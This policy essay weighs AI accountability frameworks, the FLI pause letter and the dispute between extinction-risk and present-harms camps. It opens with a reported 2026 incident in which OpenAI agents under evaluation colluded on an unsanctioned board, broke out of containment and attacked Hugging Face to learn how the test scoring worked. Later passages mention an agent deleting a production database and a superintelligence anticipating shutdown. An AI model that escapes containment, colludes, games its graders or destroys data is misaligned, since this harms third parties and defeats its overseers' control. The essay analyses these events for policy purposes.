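In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automated scoring worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable", so some details may need correction.

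The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule that started at release would not have covered it. ACM's 2023 clause is more useful because it covers high-risk systems that "operate", and agents that break into another company's servers are operating in the ordinary sense of the word. On this reading, OpenAI needed a person who could check or stop them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If so, nobody was in a position to check or stop the agents.

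ACM's 2022 accountability rule also fits this case. Under it, OpenAI would be responsible for the whole system in its setting, including the faulty test environment, even if no one could explain why each agent joined in. Hundreds of agents acted together, but it was still easy to identify the organisation that ran them.

The pause letter is harder to apply. These models would not have existed if companies had stopped at GPT-4 for good, but in 2023 FLI asked for a pause of six months. A limit on training also doesn't regulate what a company does with a model it already has. FLI's audited safety protocols are more relevant, if they cover testing. Its burden of proof is a problem here because a developer has to run a model to find out whether it is safe, and in this case running the models caused the damage. The protocols would need a standard for containing a model that nobody has yet shown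 to be safe.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of deliberately running experiments without safeguards that it keeps in its public models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta argues the company is a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta describes the attack as one of "80 known incidents". The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

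The nuisance claim is relevant to the argument about redress because it concerns danger to the public as well as the damage to Hugging Face. If it succeeds, a court could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its next models. Accountability would then lead to a preventive measure, but only months after the break-in, and only because the break-in was survivable.

It would also bind only one company. OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. If so, that is a better argument for rules that cover all the labs than for leaving OpenAI alone. FLI made a similar point in 2023, when it suggested that the labs might like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training.

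## The dispute over whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whom FLI had cited in its first footnote. Their 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, compares a language model to a parrot that strings words together without understanding them. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply to the letter on 31 March 2023. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, answered that citing people implies only that they endorse the sentence that cites them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

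### What the critics objected to

The four agreed that it was "indeed time to act" and supported some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarking, which they had recommended themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They complained that FLI exaggerated what AI can do, obscured who is responsible for AI's harms, and drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Any of these complaints could be right even if the other two are wrong.

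The four argued that inflated phrases such as "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence" make people imagine a sentient being behind the text and trust it too readily. Mitchell also objected, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear which systems counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

Safety advocates can answer that a system doesn't have to be sentient, or even especially intelligent, to be dangerous. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish two routes to extinction. People might misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen, which doesn't require superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything). Or an AI might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, which usually does assume AI of at least human level. Shiri Dori-Hacohen,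 another researcher whom FLI had cited, disliked how it had used her work but made a similar point about misuse and accident, telling Reuters that AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. If she is right, FLI could have made much of its case without mentioning digital minds.

The charge that extinction warnings exaggerate AI's capabilities was stronger in March 2023 than it is now, because the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is hard to dismiss as hype. The break-in isn't evidence of sentience, though, and the four were right that fluent text invites too much trust.

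*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Someone could describe the Hugging Face attack as "the AI went rogue" or as "OpenAI ran agents in a test environment that failed to contain them", but only the second description names a company that could be sued. ACM's accountability rule also guards against shifting responsibility from companies to their AI systems.

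FLI had addressed its demands to the labs and asked for liability, so it did hold them responsible. People also commonly blame owners who lose control of something dangerous, such as a dog that bites. But the critics have a point when the warnings come from the companies themselves, because a chief executive who signs a statement about extinction can look like a worried bystander while the company trains its next model.

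### The diversion claim

According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the four wanted people to discuss other harms instead: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Writing later in Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Bender added wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", and that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, though Tegmark said that Elon Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

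Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argues that FLI's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from the research institute Data & Society, backs the four and asks for "accountability-focused regulations" that protect people's rights. This is close to what ACM's principles recommend, although Data & Society wanted enforceable law.

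The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), whose members came from industry, universities and civil society, advised the President and the White House. In October 2023 it addressed the dispute in a two-sentence statement, *On AI and Existential Risk*. The committee wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out AI's opportunities.

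This statement puts present harms first, but only loosely. NAIAC did not claim that anyone was neglecting them, and it assigned no money or staff to either concern. The statement's second sentence also protects something the four critics had not asked anyone to protect, and a company that wanted to release a product quickly could quote that sentence against both camps.

Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn the diversion claim into a proper argument. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The argument concludes that if it does these things, it distracts from present harms.

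They judge the argument "largely unsupported". They think ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than warnings do, and note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the risks of their products. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider ineffective.

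Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at FLI, so the paper is not a disinterested source. Its version of the critics' argument also requires them to prove more than they need to, since extinction warnings could take up legislators' limited time even if they had no effect on investment.

### Three survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

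Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

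Extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third. Participants in the third experiment rated every outcome, and they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

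In the second experiment, however, extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its reported P value implies a plausible range for the true effect from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The two experiments also differed in format and sample, since participants rated one statement of each kind in the second and all of them in the third, and half the second sample was British.

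The more serious limits concern what the experiments could measure. Participants from an online panel read five headlines, far less than three years of news coverage, and gave their ratings soon afterward. They could also rate everything highly, so the ratings don't measure diversion, which is about what people neglect when they have to choose.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded from the results that the diversion claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

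### Money and lawmakers' time

Surveys of the public can't settle the critics' claim, which was mostly about regulation and enforcement. A voter can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

The available figures don't show a collapse in funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the pause letter and the CAIS statement, Ford gave it $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on efforts that mostly concern present harms.

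These figures are weak evidence against diversion. Foundations take months to decide on grants, and ChatGPT had made every aspect of AI more fashionable, so the same groups might have received even more without the extinction warnings. The figures do rule out the most extreme version of the claim, that these groups lost their funding immediately.

The best evidence that the warnings took up officials' time is the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk but compare it to a climate summit, which also concentrates on the global problem and leaves local pollution to others. The organisers likewise said that existing international and domestic processes were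 better suited to addressing bias and misinformation. Leaving those problems to other processes is reasonable only if those processes were getting enough attention.

In the United States, policymakers continued to address present harms. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as more extreme risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. These outcomes would be unexpected if extinction warnings were crowding out everything else.

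Rules against present harms have since been weakened or delayed, but extinction warnings don't seem to be the main cause. President Trump removed protections of both kinds when he revoked Biden's order. The Justice Department objected to the four-fifths rule on constitutional grounds unrelated to extinction. The critics' account fits Europe better, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, while those for high-risk uses such as hiring were delayed until December 2027. But this doesn't show that the first set of rules delayed the second. A proper test would compare hearings, staff and enforcement budgets before and after spring 2023 with an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings, and that estimate would be very hard to make.

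### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

People who think the warnings have diverted very little so far can still object to building policy around superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed case against doing so. They criticised the pause letter soon after it appeared, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accepted that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real problems but thought FLI had misdescribed them.

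*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. After a method is invented, companies have to build products, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around them, which happens slowly where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do only limited damage if people do not give it control over much, so they expect human control to remain possible without a breakthrough in giving models the right goals.

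They would therefore put most safeguards where people use AI. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show a model whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check for signs of fraud. They favour resilience, society's ability to absorb damage and recover, over restricting powerful models to a few organisations, which would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction well enough to justify drastic restrictions.

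The essay's argument is weakest for the period before a product is released. Slow adoption by hospitals does little to slow a lab that uses its own models internally, as OpenAI did with the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. Some customers are also less cautious than the essay predicts, such as the company in ACM's 2026 brief whose agent deleted its production database. Resilience also depends on enough people and institutions surviving to recover.

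Swoboda and colleagues discuss the related argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can still stop a dangerous AI. They doubt that the later ones would work, such as switching off a superintelligence, because it could anticipate the attempt. They describe FLI's pause as using an early checkpoint. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the argument assumes people have already given the system a great deal of power. On that view, the more useful checkpoint is the decision to give the system access to anything important, and ACM's high-risk clause also applies at that point.

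### Where the camps have moved

The two sides had some common ground as early as 2023. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". Nelson and Gebru had signed the same statement on AI harms. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that safety and ethics researchers still mostly work separately, even though both fields want to make models less opaque and keep people in charge of them.

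The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made its demands stricter in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition has no end date, whereas the pause FLI proposed in 2023 would have lasted at least six months. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety reported that critics such as Dean Ball objected to the lack of detail on how to enforce the prohibition.

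FLI's reasons had also broadened. Its introduction starts with economic obsolescence and loss of freedom, and mentions extinction last. FLI's condition resembles the consensus test in ACM's high-risk clause, but applies to development. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, describing it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

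The larger change came in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that a coalition had worked out in workshops and ratified in New Orleans. Its endorsers include FLI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The center's founder, Marc Rotenberg, who had helped with ACM's 2022 principles and signed the pause letter, also endorsed it. So did Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who in 2023 had called extinction talk a "ghost story". FLI's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists none of the four *Stochastic Parrots* authors among the endorsers.

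The declaration repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence but also contains much that the critics wanted in 2023. Under "No Liability Shield", a company could not escape legal responsibility by blaming its AI, which addresses nearly the same problem the critics raised about hidden responsibility. People would have the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, including in training sets. When a system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible.

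FLI has also funded work on present harms. In 2026 it launched an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, aimed partly at people already affected by AI, and agreed to help Florida set up a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Polling for the declaration suggests that voters, too, see little conflict between addressing present harms and extinction risk. Of 1,004 likely voters, 73 per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72 per cent wanted companies held legally responsible for harm, and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. The coalition's own polling may overstate support for its principles, but the three figures are too close to show a clear order of priority.

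None of the 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination, the problem that started ACM's work on algorithms. The rejected applicant in the hiring example could use the data rights and perhaps the rule on liability for defects, but nothing in the text requires a tool to treat group A and group B fairly. The endorsers range from Ralph Nader to Steve Bannon, and a principle on discrimination might have driven some of them away, while harm to children was a present harm they could agree on more easily.

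In July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). They singled out the danger of AI systems designing their own successors too quickly for people to understand or control. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

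In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require frontier labs to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. ACM also wanted mandatory assessment and independent checks for high-impact systems, but the power to block training would go further than anything in its principles.

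David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Data & Society had raised a similar worry in 2023, writing that the public did not need the industry to set the values for these systems. Government-appointed testers with the power to publish would make capture harder, but they would test frontier models, not a biased hiring tool that an employer bought from a small vendor.
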